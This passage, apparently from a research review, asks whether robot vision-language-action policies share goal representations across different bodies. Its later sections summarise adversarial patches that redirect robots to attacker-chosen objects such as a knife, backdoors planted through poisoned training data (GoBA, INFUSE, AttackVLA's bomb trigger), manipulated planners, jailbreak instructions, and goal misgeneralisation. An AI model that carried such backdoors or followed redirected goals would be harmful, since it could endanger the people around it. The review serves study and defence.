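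This doesn't show that the code leaves the body out, because a decoder that always receives E may learn to rely on it even if the code also identifies the robot. Choo and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder is less sensitive to E because changes in the scene give cues that robots can share. But the pictures also show the robot, so the encoder could identify the body without E. The text encoder could do the same, since it receives a picture of a particular arm along with the instruction. Its code may therefore not apply to other robots, even though the instruction does.

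When the researchers looked for the closest match among 2,048 samples, they paired recorded commands with the right pictures 96.7% of the time, and with the right instruction and current picture 91.9% of the time. This shows that the three encoders produce matching codes for the same moment, but not that two robots making the same movement get the same code. Training treats every other sample in the batch as a mismatch, including another robot making the same movement. Any similarity between different robots' codes has to arise indirectly, for example because the robots share a decoder. A direct test would be to decode one robot's code with another's E and list of joints, and see whether the second robot makes the corresponding movement.

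The text encoder contains something closer to a goal. It first summarises the instruction alone in four vectors that help fill in missing words. Choo and colleagues call this summary "task-level intent" and keep it separate from the movement code. The summary is the same for every robot because it comes only from the words, so its independence from the body shows only that two arms can receive the same sentence.

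Combining the summary with the current picture produces useful behaviour. With no further training, the text encoder and decoder controlled a simulated Panda arm and succeeded in 65.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so the words must help select the next movement. On long tasks, the success rate was 17.8%.

Choo and colleagues also adapted the system to two real robots by fitting E and a few related settings to a recording of at most ten seconds. A policy using the adapted code succeeded in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 70.0% for a fully fine-tuned π0. But the policy learned every task from 20 new demonstrations on the robot that would perform it, so only the way of coding movements transferred, not knowledge of the tasks.

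### What a map of the codes can hide

Some researchers judge a shared code by plotting it with t-SNE or UMAP. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on ten simulated tasks with five robots, from a 4.5 kg Unitree arm to a 33.5 kg UR10e. An encoder summarises the recent history of each attempt in one vector. In a t-SNE plot, these vectors cluster mainly by task, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder emphasises intent over the robot's characteristics.

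A task label such as "open the drawer" is closer to a goal than a half-second movement is. However, the encoder was trained to group attempts at the same task and separate different tasks, so the clusters mostly confirm that the training worked. The encoder also receives the object's state and the goal position. Every robot takes its commands as gripper movements, so attempts at the same task may also cluster because the grippers follow similar paths.

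The map can't show that the robot's identity is gone, because it is coloured only by task, and each cluster could contain a separate patch for every robot. Another part of the training favours keeping information about the robot in the vector, because the network uses the vector to predict how a given arm will respond to a command. The training that separates the tasks also contributed little to performance. Removing it lowered success from 93.2% to 90.6% on familiar robots and from 93.2% to 91.4% on new ones.

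Colouring the map by robot would help, but a two-dimensional map has to discard most of the distances between codes. Suppose a code has 32 numbers. The first 31 vary independently with the movement, each with a variance of 1, and the last is +0.5 for one robot and −0.5 for the other. A probe can identify the robot perfectly from the last number. But movement contributes an average of 62 to the squared distance between two random codes, and a change of robot adds only 1, so a map based on which codes are close together will show the robots thoroughly mixed.

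In Mohan and colleagues' maps, the hands overlap with no clear clusters, yet the linear probe identified the hand at about three times the chance rate.

Visible clusters can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) reviews evidence that t-SNE can hide real clusters and that both methods often misrepresent which points are neighbours. Redrawing the map isn't a reliable check, because *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters on some datasets change from run to run, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. Choo and colleagues caution that their t-SNE map doesn't establish that the code is independent of the body.

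Codes for different robots may also separate because of where the cameras are. Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, mapped codes for people, a humanoid robot and a Franka arm. When the model learned only to predict pictures, the people and the humanoid formed one cluster and the Franka another. The researchers suspect that the codes reflected the viewpoint, because the first two datasets use head-mounted cameras and the Franka dataset uses an external one. After they also trained the model to recover the recorded movements, the codes for all three overlapped.

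### "Move left" and "clear the table"

Huang and colleagues also took a code from a video of a robot and used it to generate a video of a person. The robot's right gripper and the person's right hand both moved to the right and upwards. They say the code represents the direction of motion in the image. Even "move left" may therefore depend on the camera's position, since a leftward movement looks rightward from the other side of the table.

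A code inferred from two pictures can't contain much more of the goal than the movement between them reveals. If a robot lifts a cup in the same way whether it will put it in the sink or on a shelf, the pictures of the lift are identical, so the inverse model must produce the same code, z, both times. The codes could differ only if the destination already affected the lift, for example by changing the grip. A policy that predicts z does receive the instruction, but it is trained to match codes that leave the destination out. At 0.2 seconds per code, a minute spent clearing a table takes 300 codes, and none of them needs to represent the goal of a clear table.

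In *UniLAP*, Yao, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions affect such codes by giving their policy the same picture with different instructions and comparing the codes it predicted. Changing the verb shifted the code 2.7 times as far as the background level, changing the location 4.3 times, and removing the instruction 17.5 times. Replacing the object's name had barely any effect, much like paraphrasing the instruction. The code seems to contain information about the movement and its location, but little about the named object. Alternatively, the policy may ignore the name and act on the scene, as the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested often did.

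*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists as an open question whether latent actions represent things a robot can do or only clusters of visual motion. It proposes keeping one body and one class of tasks out of training, then checking whether a code has the same effect on objects when the new body uses it. Passing that test would show that the shared codes capture more than how a movement looks, but not that they represent its goal.

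To look for a shared goal, researchers would have to examine the policy that chooses the codes. They could put a bell, a stapler and a switch in every scene, teach both of Alvarez and colleagues' robots to use all three, and train a probe on the policy's activations to predict which object the Aloha will go for. They would then test the probe on the policy's activations when it controls the Franka, with the objects in new places so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting only whether the robot will go left or right.

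## A proof that a representation sufficient for movement reveals the body

Researchers could identify the robot from several of the shared action codes, although the codes were meant to exclude that information. Shojaei (2026), in *Task Representations Sufficient for Control Cannot Hide the Robot Body*, proves that in some cases excluding it is impossible. If a representation predicts a robot's movement precisely, and differently built robots move in recognisably different ways, the representation must reveal which robot is moving.

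The theorem is compatible with body-independent goals. It concerns the exact movement a robot makes, and many different movements can achieve the same goal. It also concerns only whether a representation contains any trace of the body, and a network can keep such a trace while representing the goal identically for every robot.

### What the theorem assumes

Let m be the body, one of a small number of robots, and let y be what the robot does in response to a command. Shojaei calls y the realised outcome, but in the experiments it is only the velocity of a legged robot's trunk or an arm's gripper at one moment. The representation z is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from the robot's sensor readings. The theorem relates three properties.

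- *Sufficiency*: a decoder g that receives only z predicts the velocity with a small average squared error, E|y − g(z)|² ≤ ε.
- *Invariance*: no classifier can identify the body from z much better than by guessing.
- *Body-coupling*: the accuracy a with which the best classifier can identify the body from the velocity y itself. This depends only on the robots and the task, so researchers can measure it before they train any representation.

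Shojaei describes a z that meets the definition of sufficiency as sufficient for control, but a policy can control a robot even if its z doesn't meet that definition. The decoder in the definition receives only z. A VLA's action expert can often identify the robot from its joint positions, so z doesn't have to contain that information.

### The proof in three steps

The decoder g maps z to a predicted velocity, and a classifier ψ, trained on real velocities, predicts the body from a velocity. Applying ψ to the output of g gives ψ(g(z)), a prediction of the body that uses only z. This makes ψ(g(z)) a probe on z, so the best possible probe on z must be at least as accurate.

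With a perfect decoder, g(z) equals y and the combined probe has accuracy a. A real decoder makes errors, and an error matters if it carries the predicted velocity across a boundary where ψ changes its guess. Choose any distance t, and let δ(t) be the share of real velocities that lie within t of such a boundary. The guess can change only if the velocity was that close to a boundary or the decoder missed by more than t. By Markov's inequality, the decoder can miss by more than t in at most a share ε/t² of cases. Therefore

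accuracy from z ≥ a − [δ(t) + ε/t²],

and since this holds for every t, we can use whichever t gives the highest guarantee.

Suppose ψ identifies three equally common robots from their true velocities 90% of the time, and 5% of velocities lie within 0.1 m/s of a boundary. If the decoder's average squared error is 0.0005, a typical error of about 2 cm/s, then using decoded velocities lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 + 0.0005/0.01 = 0.10. A probe can therefore identify the robot from z at least 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

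With ten times the squared error, the same margin guarantees only 35%. Widening the margin to 0.2 m/s raises the guarantee to 57.5% if 20% of velocities lie within that distance of a boundary, because the loss is then at most 0.20 + 0.005/0.04 = 0.325. The theorem gives a strong guarantee only when the decoder's errors are much smaller than the differences that identify the robots.

No encoder or training method can get below this lower bound, because a and δ(t) depend only on how the robots move. Shojaei states the theorem for continuous representations, but no step of the proof uses continuity, so a list of discrete symbols would also reveal the body if it were long enough to specify the velocity precisely.

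### How a velocity gives the robot away

Shojaei tested the theorem on simulated walkers with four, six and eight legs, and on simulated Panda, Kuka iiwa and UR10e arms. Within each group, the robots have different numbers of joints and sensor readings. Each walker had its own separately trained policy, so these experiments don't involve a cross-embodiment policy.

Shojaei measured body-coupling with two probes on the bare velocities. The linear probe can only compare weighted sums of the three velocity components. The strong probe is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn rules such as "very fast or very slow means four legs".

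| What the probe received | Linear probe | Strong probe |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the walkers | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Gripper velocity of the arms | 33.5% | 85.8% |
| Trained three-number representation, walkers | 39.6% | 98.3% |
| Trained three-number representation, arms | 36.0% | 92.0% |

Guessing would give 33.3%. For the bare velocities, Shojaei put each run entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe couldn't succeed by matching neighbouring moments from the same run.

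The walkers show how a linear probe can miss so much information about the body. Forward speed varies most for the four-legged robot, with a standard deviation of 0.229, compared with 0.156 for six legs and 0.090 for eight. A robot moving much faster or slower than average is therefore more likely to have four legs, and one moving near the average speed is more likely to have eight. A linear probe can't use this pattern, because it can only treat higher speeds as evidence for one robot and lower speeds as evidence for another.

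Differences in spread can explain only part of the fingerprint. If the three speeds followed bell curves with the same average, the best classifier based on forward speed alone would be right only about 48% of the time. Most of the fingerprint must lie in finer details or in how the three components of velocity vary together. The spreads for the arms are almost the same, so their fingerprint consists entirely of these subtler differences.

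Shojaei also tried to remove information about the body from the trained representations with an adversary, a classifier trained to identify the robot while the encoder is trained to make it fail. On one of the arms' representations, the adversary's accuracy ended at 40.6%, not far above chance, but a random forest trained afterwards reached 80.3%. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had found the same problem in language networks. In their *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, new classifiers could still recover facts about a text's author after the adversaries had fallen to chance.

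A single probe, even a strong one, can miss information that a representation contains. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), a neural-network probe performed at chance on activations from which another kind of nonlinear classifier recovered the supposedly erased attribute about 80% of the time. After further processing of the activations, the neural network did about as well as the other classifier. The information had been there before, but in a form that was hard for the network to learn. A claim that the body is absent from a representation therefore needs several kinds of probe, all trained after the representation is finished.

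### Encoders that had learned nothing

Shojaei trained nine representations for the walkers, one for each combination of size (3, 8 or 16 numbers) and adversary (absent, weak or strong). The random forest identified the body from each at least 98% of the time, but a control experiment undermines this result as evidence for the theorem.

In the control, Shojaei gave each walker an untrained encoder with random weights. From the output of these encoders, the random forest identified the walker 100% of the time and the linear probe 85.6% of the time. Each robot has its own encoder and a different set of sensors, so the encoders produce recognisably different numbers. The trained representations also have this difference, whether or not they predict velocity well. One accounted for only 16% of the variance in velocity, but the walker could still be identified from it 98.3% of the time.

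Shojaei accepts that the nine results don't show that sufficiency causes the leak, and bases the argument mainly on the velocities alone. A representation containing only the true velocity would reveal the walker about 90% of the time, so something else must account for the last few percentage points in the trained representations.

The most direct test of the proof is to build its combined probe, in which a classifier identifies the body from a decoder's velocity predictions. On one trained representation, the classifier was right 90.9% of the time when it received true velocities and 57.6% of the time when it received the decoder's predictions. The second figure is still well above chance, so the decoded movement does carry information about the body. But the decoder's errors removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing, even though the decoder accounted for 94.4%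 of the variance in velocity.

Nobody has yet confirmed the theorem on a VLA. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a companion paper by Shojaei, reports an attempt on a released model with data from five robots. A random forest identified the robot perfectly from every layer, but it did equally well from camera images shrunk to eight by eight pixels. The five datasets came from different laboratories, so the random forest could tell the robots apart by the room. Removing linearly encoded information about the robot from the activations cut a linear probe's accuracy to 7.9%, but a random forest still reached 71.5%. Shojaei concludes that this model can't validate the theorem.

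### Rounding off the fingerprint

If the body shows only in the fine details of movement, a representation without those details won't reveal it. Shojaei replaced the continuous representation with one of K symbols shared by all robots. In the table, R² is the share of velocity variance that the representation still accounts for.

| Representation | Walkers: body identified | Walkers: R² | Arms: body identified | Arms: R² |
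|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 89.4% | 1.000 | 93.2% | 1.000 |
| 64 symbols | 46.5% | 0.989 | – | – |
| 32 symbols | 44.0% | 0.977 | 62.9% | 0.922 |
| 16 symbols | 42.4% | 0.950 | 51.0% | 0.865 |
| 8 symbols | 40.3% | 0.894 | 44.0% | 0.775 |
| 4 symbols | 39.1% | 0.809 | 39.1% | 0.607 |
| 2 symbols | 36.7% | 0.590 | 36.2% | 0.295 |

With eight symbols, the walkers' code keeps 89% of the task signal, and a probe can identify the body from it only slightly more often than by guessing. A stronger probe is unlikely to do much better, because the most any probe can do is match each symbol to its most likely robot. For the arms, hiding the body equally well requires a coarser code, which loses more of the task signal.

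The 64-symbol code also shows how little the theorem guarantees in practice. It predicts the walkers' velocity more accurately than any of the nine trained representations, the best of which had an R² of 0.959, yet it reveals the body only 46.5% of the time. The theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the error and not on the kind of code, so it applies to this code too and can't exceed about 46.5% for any representation of the walkers with an equal or larger error. That includes all nine trained representations, whose much larger leaks come from their encoders.

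The theorem may guarantee more for the arms, where some trained representations had an R² of 0.997 or higher. Shojaei reports no arm results for untrained encoders or a combined probe, so it's hard to say how much of the arms' leak the theorem explains.

A smooth code can also hide the body if it is nearly as coarse as a discrete one. Shojaei blended eight typical values, weighting each by its closeness to the current value. When the nearest value dominated the blend, the random forest identified the walker 41.3% of the time. More even blends preserved the exact velocity better, but the forest's accuracy rose to between 72% and 81%.

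### A goal is not a velocity

Even the coarse symbols, such as "walking forward at about half a metre per second", describe movement and don't specify where the robot should end up. To apply the theorem to goals, we have to replace the velocity y with an outcome such as "cup in sink".

If two arms both put the cup in the sink every time, you can't tell from the outcome which arm did it. Body-coupling is then at chance, and the theorem gives no lower bound on how much the representation must reveal about the body. Shojaei acknowledges this exception and gives "reached the target" as an example of an outcome that different bodies can share.

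Actual results can still reveal which robot acted if one is more reliable. Suppose the light arm succeeds in 90% of attempts and the heavy arm in 60%. Someone who guesses "light" after each success and "heavy" after each failure will be right about 90% of the light arm's attempts and 40% of the heavy arm's, an average of 65%. Both arms were pursuing the same goal, so it's better to apply the theorem to the intended outcome than to the achieved one.

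Shojaei concludes that the part of a system shared between bodies must be coarse. That follows only if the shared part describes the movement the robot ends up making. The exact coordinates of a cup are as fine-grained as a velocity, but they are the same whichever arm reaches for it. The shared part only has to describe something the body doesn't affect, and making the description coarse is one way to do that.

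*A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), another of Shojaei's companion papers, supports this. Six simulated arms had to touch up to four points in order. Policies trained on one arm and then adapted to another succeeded 59.0% of the time on sequences of two to four points when a plan specified the next point, and 1.8% of the time when they had to infer it. So which point comes next is coarse information that different arms can use.

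The policy also needed to know where the point was, and it succeeded more often when that information was more precise. Giving the distance to the point as continuous coordinates led to the 59.0% success rate. Replacing the coordinates with one of 78 combinations of direction and distance reduced it to 48.0%, and a blend of eight typical values reduced it to 10.2%, because the blend was too crude to place the gripper. Shojaei wrote the plan by hand, so this experiment shows that different arms can use a shared goal, but not whether a network would learn one.

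### Robots that get different requests

Even a perfectly shared code for goals can reveal the body if different robots usually get different requests. Suppose people ask the heavy arm for the cup 80% of the time and the light arm for the cup 30% of the time, and otherwise ask for the sponge. The network uses the same pattern for "cup" on both arms, and likewise for "sponge", and neither pattern encodes anything about the arms' joints or movements. A probe that guesses "heavy" for the cup and "light" for the sponge is still right 80% of the time on the heavy arm and 70% on the light one, for an average of 75%.

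Removing this trace of the arm would also damage the representation of the goal. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a related theorem about groups of people. If a predictor's output doesn't depend on the group, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference between how often the outcome occurs in each group. For the two arms, that difference is 50 percentage points, so a network that chose the object from a representation with no trace of the arm would choose wrongly at least 25% of the time on at least one of them. If both arms get the same mix of requests, the difference is zero and the theorem no longer implies any errors.

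In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a more drastic result, which a short calculation illustrates. Let C be the distribution of the code when someone asks for the cup, and S its distribution when someone asks for the sponge, each the same for both arms. Overall, the heavy arm's codes have the distribution 0.8C + 0.2S and the light arm's 0.3C + 0.7S. If the code must also hide the arm overall, these mixtures must be equal. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.5(C − S) = 0, so C and S are the same and the code can't distinguish the cup from the sponge. They also show that hiding the group (here, the arm) only partially can preserve some of the useful information.

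A probe can identify the robot from a policy's goal representation because the robots had different mixes of tasks, so that is the first thing to check. Alvarez and colleagues' two robots had different mixes. Training an adversary on such data to remove information about the body would also push the network to discard information about the task.

### Keeping the body in a separate part

The theorem allows a factorised code, which reveals the body but represents the goal in the same way for every robot. It rules out only a representation that hides the body and can also, on its own, predict the body's exact movements.

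A system can have a part that contains no information about the body if the decoder receives the body's identity separately. The functional representation lemma, which *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) extends, shows that this is always possible in principle. For any two variables X and Y, there is a third variable Z that is independent of X and, together with X, determines Y. If X is the robot and Y is its movement, Z is a description of the movement that contains no information about the robot.

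For the walkers, Z could be how unusual a speed is for the robot. If each robot's speeds follow a bell curve, a Z of 1.5 means a speed 1.5 standard deviations above that robot's average, which is 0.34 above average for the four-legged robot and 0.14 for the eight-legged one. This value is equally likely for either robot, so it can't be used to tell which one is walking, but together with the robot's identity it gives the exact speed.

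In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use the same idea to remove an attribute such as gender from a language model's activations. An encoder produces a code that is independent of the attribute, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code and the attribute's label. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, the code has kept all the other information in them. The proof assumes that this other information is statistically independent of the attribute, which for robots would mean giving every body the same mix of goals.

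The earlier code g·b meets all these conditions but is entangled, so a code that meets them may still represent the goal differently on each robot.

*SCAR* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic theorem that leaves the same gap. Its network infers a latent action from video while an adversary tries to identify the robot. Under certain conditions, including that the true action is independent of the body, training recovers the shared action, but only up to a separate reversible mapping for each robot. One of these mappings could swap left and right, or cup and sponge. This result doesn't conflict with Shojaei's, because the network that predicts the next images also sees the current ones, which show the robot.

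Something else has to align the robots' codes. Choo and colleagues note that a network can learn to reconstruct actions without representing similar behaviour similarly on different robots, so they also align the codes with images and instructions. For goals, the natural basis for alignment would be the result that both robots bring about. Researchers could train the network to give the same code to any two attempts that leave the cup in the sink, whichever arm made them, and supply the arm's identity separately. A cross-body probe for objects left out of the alignment would then show whether the network represents the two arms' goals in the same way.

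## Attacks and unwanted goals on more than one robot

If a network represents goals in the same way for two arms, an attack that makes one arm pursue the wrong object should also affect the other. Security researchers can now make robots pursue the wrong object, either by putting misleading pictures in front of their cameras or by tampering with their training data. Many report that their attacks transfer, but usually to another model or scene. An attack tests whether goals are independent of the body only if the same attacked model runs on two different bodies.

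### Wrong objects and wrong movements

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has computed to mislead a network. The attacker can alter the camera's images directly or print a patch and place it in the scene. A backdoor is a hidden response that a network learns in training. The robot behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular mug, and then does something else.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* and similar surveys distinguish attacks that only disrupt a robot from those that give it a new target. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors, illustrates the difference with three backdoor attacks on a simulated task in which the robot is told to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. When the trigger from *BadVLA* (2025) is in view, the robot moves away from the objects. DropVLA opens the gripper while the robot is reaching for one of them. GoBA makes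 the robot pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead. All three attacks make the robot fail, but only GoBA gives it a new target. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues developed GoBA in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) because most earlier backdoors only caused failure.

A backdoor's trigger and its response can both depend on the robot's body. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting position, which an arm with different joints may be unable to reproduce. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) planted a body-dependent response by training SmolVLA on 320 clean demonstrations and three poisoned ones. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the real arm they tested never completed its task and locked into one fixed joint configuration. The same joint angles would put a differently built arm in a different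 pose. A mug and a toxic box are the same for every robot, so a backdoor like GoBA has a better chance of working on another body.

*AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor in which the word "magic" and a purple ball together make the robot pick up a bomb. This could look like pursuing a goal, but the researchers trained the robot to perform a set sequence of actions. If the robot still found the bomb after someone moved it, that would suggest it was pursuing the bomb rather than repeating the sequence.

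### Pictures that replace the requested task

Some VLAs produce intermediate reasoning before they act, such as the next step in words, a box around an object or a path across the image. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used printed or simulated patches to change this reasoning and the actions that follow, without changing the user's instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same criterion for an improved method, TRACO, which also works on VLAs that don't write out their reasoning.

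| Attack in simulation | Models | Success on layouts used to make the attack | Success on new layouts | Success with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP, patch | 3 | 52.5% | 51.6% | 1.6% |
| TRACO, whole image | 5 | 85.2% | 75.9% | 0.1% or less |
| TRACO, patch | 5 | 53.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |

The results from the new layouts are the most informative. The objects changed places while the attacker's picture stayed the same, and the robots still completed the attacker's task nearly as often. A robot following a stored path would have missed any object that had moved far enough. The picture therefore seems to have changed the policy's goal, while the policy used its cameras to choose the movements.

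Both teams also attacked real robots. Huang and colleagues told a robot to pick up a carrot while a patch was meant to steer it towards a knife. The patch changed the robot's reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 attempts, but the robot picked up the knife in only five. When the patches were designed as tablecloths, which the objects partly covered, the robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 attempts with one design and 17 of 50 with another. Ye and colleagues asked an SO-101 arm for a toy bee, and their patch made it pick up a watch in 8 of 15 attempts, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. Without a patch, the arm picked up the requested object, whether bee or watch, at least 93% of the time.

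These attacks worked on several robots, but the researchers computed a new one for each model and pair of tasks. Their success therefore doesn't show that goals are represented the same way across robots.

The patches were much less effective even on close variants of the same model. One of Huang and colleagues' patches succeeded 48.1% of the time on a fine-tuned version of MolmoAct, a predecessor of MolmoAct2, but only 18.4% on the version without that fine-tuning. For InstructVLA, success fell from 33.1% to 9.2% on a variant that also received the robot's own state as input. Ye and colleagues' patches succeeded at most 12.0% of the time on such a variant.

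These failures are weak evidence about transfer between bodies. A patch can exploit details of one set of weights, and a cross-embodiment policy uses the same weights on every robot. An attack that fails on a slightly different model could therefore still work when the original model controls a very different arm.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Attacks that only need to make the robot fail transfer more easily. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a 25 cm square patch that lies under one of the objects in a task. They computed two versions using FastWAM, then tested both unchanged on four other policies. On LaWAM, another world-action model, average success fell from 99.0% to 41.8% with one version and 36.8% with the other, but only to 92.3% with a random patch. On π0, it fell from 93.0% to 24.3% and 26.0%, compared with 76.3% for the random patch.

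An attacker can also choose which object the robot will mishandle. In tasks with two objects to move, the researchers put the patch under the second. The robots completed 17 of 600 attempts, and in 89% of the failures they had already handled the first object correctly. The patch interferes with one part of the task but doesn't give the robot a new goal. All the simulated trials used LIBERO, so they involved the same kind of arm.

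Liu and colleagues computed the patch from the last layer of FastWAM's action expert, the part closest to movement, but it also worked on policies that generate movements differently. The patch can affect that layer only through the image encoder, so it probably disrupts visual features that the models share. The layer used to design an attack therefore doesn't reliably show where the attack takes effect.

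*VLA-Hijack* (2026) comes closer to testing a change of body. It made patches using OpenVLA and recordings from Bridge, a dataset of a real WidowX arm, and tested them on 12 models in LIBERO. The patches performed about three times as well as the best earlier attacks. But the arm, the scene and usually the model all changed, so this result can't isolate the effect of the body.

The transfer also seems to depend on how the models recognise a robot. The patch creates a phantom arm by imitating the visual features that the models associate with robot arms. This suggests that different arms share a visual representation of "robot arm", which represents the body, not a goal. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) detects such attacks using the joint sensors, which show where the arm really is.

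Other claims of generality can be misleading too. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) say in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that their patch requires no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot. This claim is about what an attacker needs to know, and their tests in LIBERO don't show that one patch works on different bodies. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports transfer to an unfamiliar model and a real robot, but again the attack makes the robot fail rather than pursue a goal the attacker chose.

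### A backdoor that survived a change of arm

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test across bodies. They designed a backdoor, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning and planted it in SpatialVLA using LIBERO's simulated Franka arm. They then fine-tuned the model on clean WidowX recordings, as a customer might, and tested it on a simulated WidowX.

Their attack score is

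A = (1 − s₁/c₁) · (s₀/c₀),

capped at 100%. Here s₁ and s₀ are the manipulated model's success rates with and without the trigger, and c₁ and c₀ are those of a clean model. The score is high if the trigger makes the robot fail and the robot otherwise works normally. INFUSE averaged 91.7% over four WidowX tasks, compared with 39.4% for BadVLA. On three of the tasks, the clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time, so there was little success to take away. The fourth task, putting an aubergine in a basket, gives clearer evidence. The manipulated model succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger and never with it.

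The network therefore still responded to the trigger when it controlled another arm, even after fine-tuning on that arm. But the score counts only failures, so it doesn't show whether the WidowX pursued the same wrong outcome as the Franka, made movements meant for the Franka or behaved incoherently. Fine-tuning had also changed the weights, so the two arms didn't run exactly the same network.

Zhou and colleagues also compared places to plant the backdoor in OpenVLA, testing in LIBERO. After clean fine-tuning, the attack score was 95.3% for a backdoor in the vision and language parts, 42.2% for one spread through the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, such as the action head, which produces the movements. Fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, so it overwrote much less of a backdoor planted there.

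A backdoor in the late, movement-specific layers may therefore disappear when someone adapts the model to a new robot. But it remains if one cross-embodiment policy runs on both robots without fine-tuning. Whether it then moves both arms in the same way depends on the command format, as it does for replayed activity. *FlowHijack*, by An, Luo and colleagues, targets this late stage in models such as π0 by manipulating v, the direction of change that turns noise into an action chunk. Even if such a backdoor worked on every arm, the reason could be a shared movement rather than a shared goal.

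| Attack | What counted as success | What changed between making and testing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP and TRACO | Completing the attacker's task | Layout or, in separate tests, model variant |
| Patch under an object | Failing the user's task | Model and tasks |
| VLA-Hijack | Failing the user's task | Arm, scene and usually model |
| INFUSE on the WidowX | Failing only when the trigger is present | Arm and scene, with fine-tuning in between |

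None of these experiments ran one unchanged policy on two bodies with the same task and scene, and none showed a chosen wrong goal transferring from one body to another.

### Goals passed on as text

A wrong goal can also reach several robots without shared activations. Many systems use a high-level model to plan and a low-level model to move. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes Hi Robot, whose planner turns "make me a sandwich" into steps such as "pick up two slices" for a VLA to carry out. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that a VLA with even a simple planner often performs better than a VLA alone.

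Let the planner P produce a text t from the request r and the camera images o, and let robot b have its own controller π_b:

t = P(r, o), a = π_b(o, t).

Suppose a manipulated planner outputs "hand the person the knife" when the user asked for an apple. Every robot that can interpret and follow that sentence will then reach for the knife. This holds even if the controllers are separate networks from different companies, and even if they represent goals in a way that is entangled with the body or don't represent goals at all, because the sentence itself is independent of the body.

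Researchers have planted backdoors in high-level models. In *BEAT*, an object in the scene makes an agent follow an attacker's multi-step plan. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Trojan-Robot, an attack that inserts a manipulated vision-language model into a modular robot system and has worked on physical robots.

Whether a wrong goal transfers from one robot to another depends on what the text command describes. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs for a WidowX arm to accept commands ranging from "put the carrot in the pot" to "move left" and lists of pixel positions. "Put the carrot in the pot" means the same for any robot, but "move left" and pixel positions depend on where the robot and its camera are. The same planner could therefore give a goal to one robot and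 a useless movement to another.

Changing a robot's written reasoning changes what it does only if the controller follows that text. Huang and colleagues gave vision-language-action models an instruction for one task and written reasoning for another. GraspVLA followed the reasoning in 94.2% of attempts and never followed the instruction. MolmoAct followed the reasoning in 12.9% of attempts and the instruction in 16.3%. With InstructVLA, a patch that targeted only the reasoning could produce the attacker's text, but the robot often just repeated the same movements. It completed the attacker's task in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 33.7% when the patch also targeted the actions.

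Text can also help defenders, because people and programs can read it. Huang and colleagues built a detector that compares the subtask that InstructVLA writes with the user's instruction. It rejected 91.9% of attacks and accepted 86.1% of normal reasoning. The detector reads only text, so it needs no information about the robot's joints.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies instructions that read as the user's task and don't mention the attacker's, but make the robot produce the final scene the attacker wants. The wrong goal comes from how one VLA responds to unusual wording, so another robot given the same instruction could still do what the user wanted.

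*JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested openly dangerous instructions, which caused unsafe or failed movements in LingBot-VA 84.2% of the time in the RoboTwin simulator. It also tested Cosmos Policy and π0.5 in LIBERO to see how far the risk generalises. But these tests count an attack as successful even if the arm only gets stuck, so they don't measure whether a goal transfers.

### Wrong goals that nobody planted

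A policy can learn an unwanted goal from ordinary training data. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

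*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts the distinction that Langosco and colleagues drew between having the wrong goal and losing a capability. An agent that tries to reach the coin but falls into a pit has lost a capability, while one that skillfully runs past the coin has the wrong goal.

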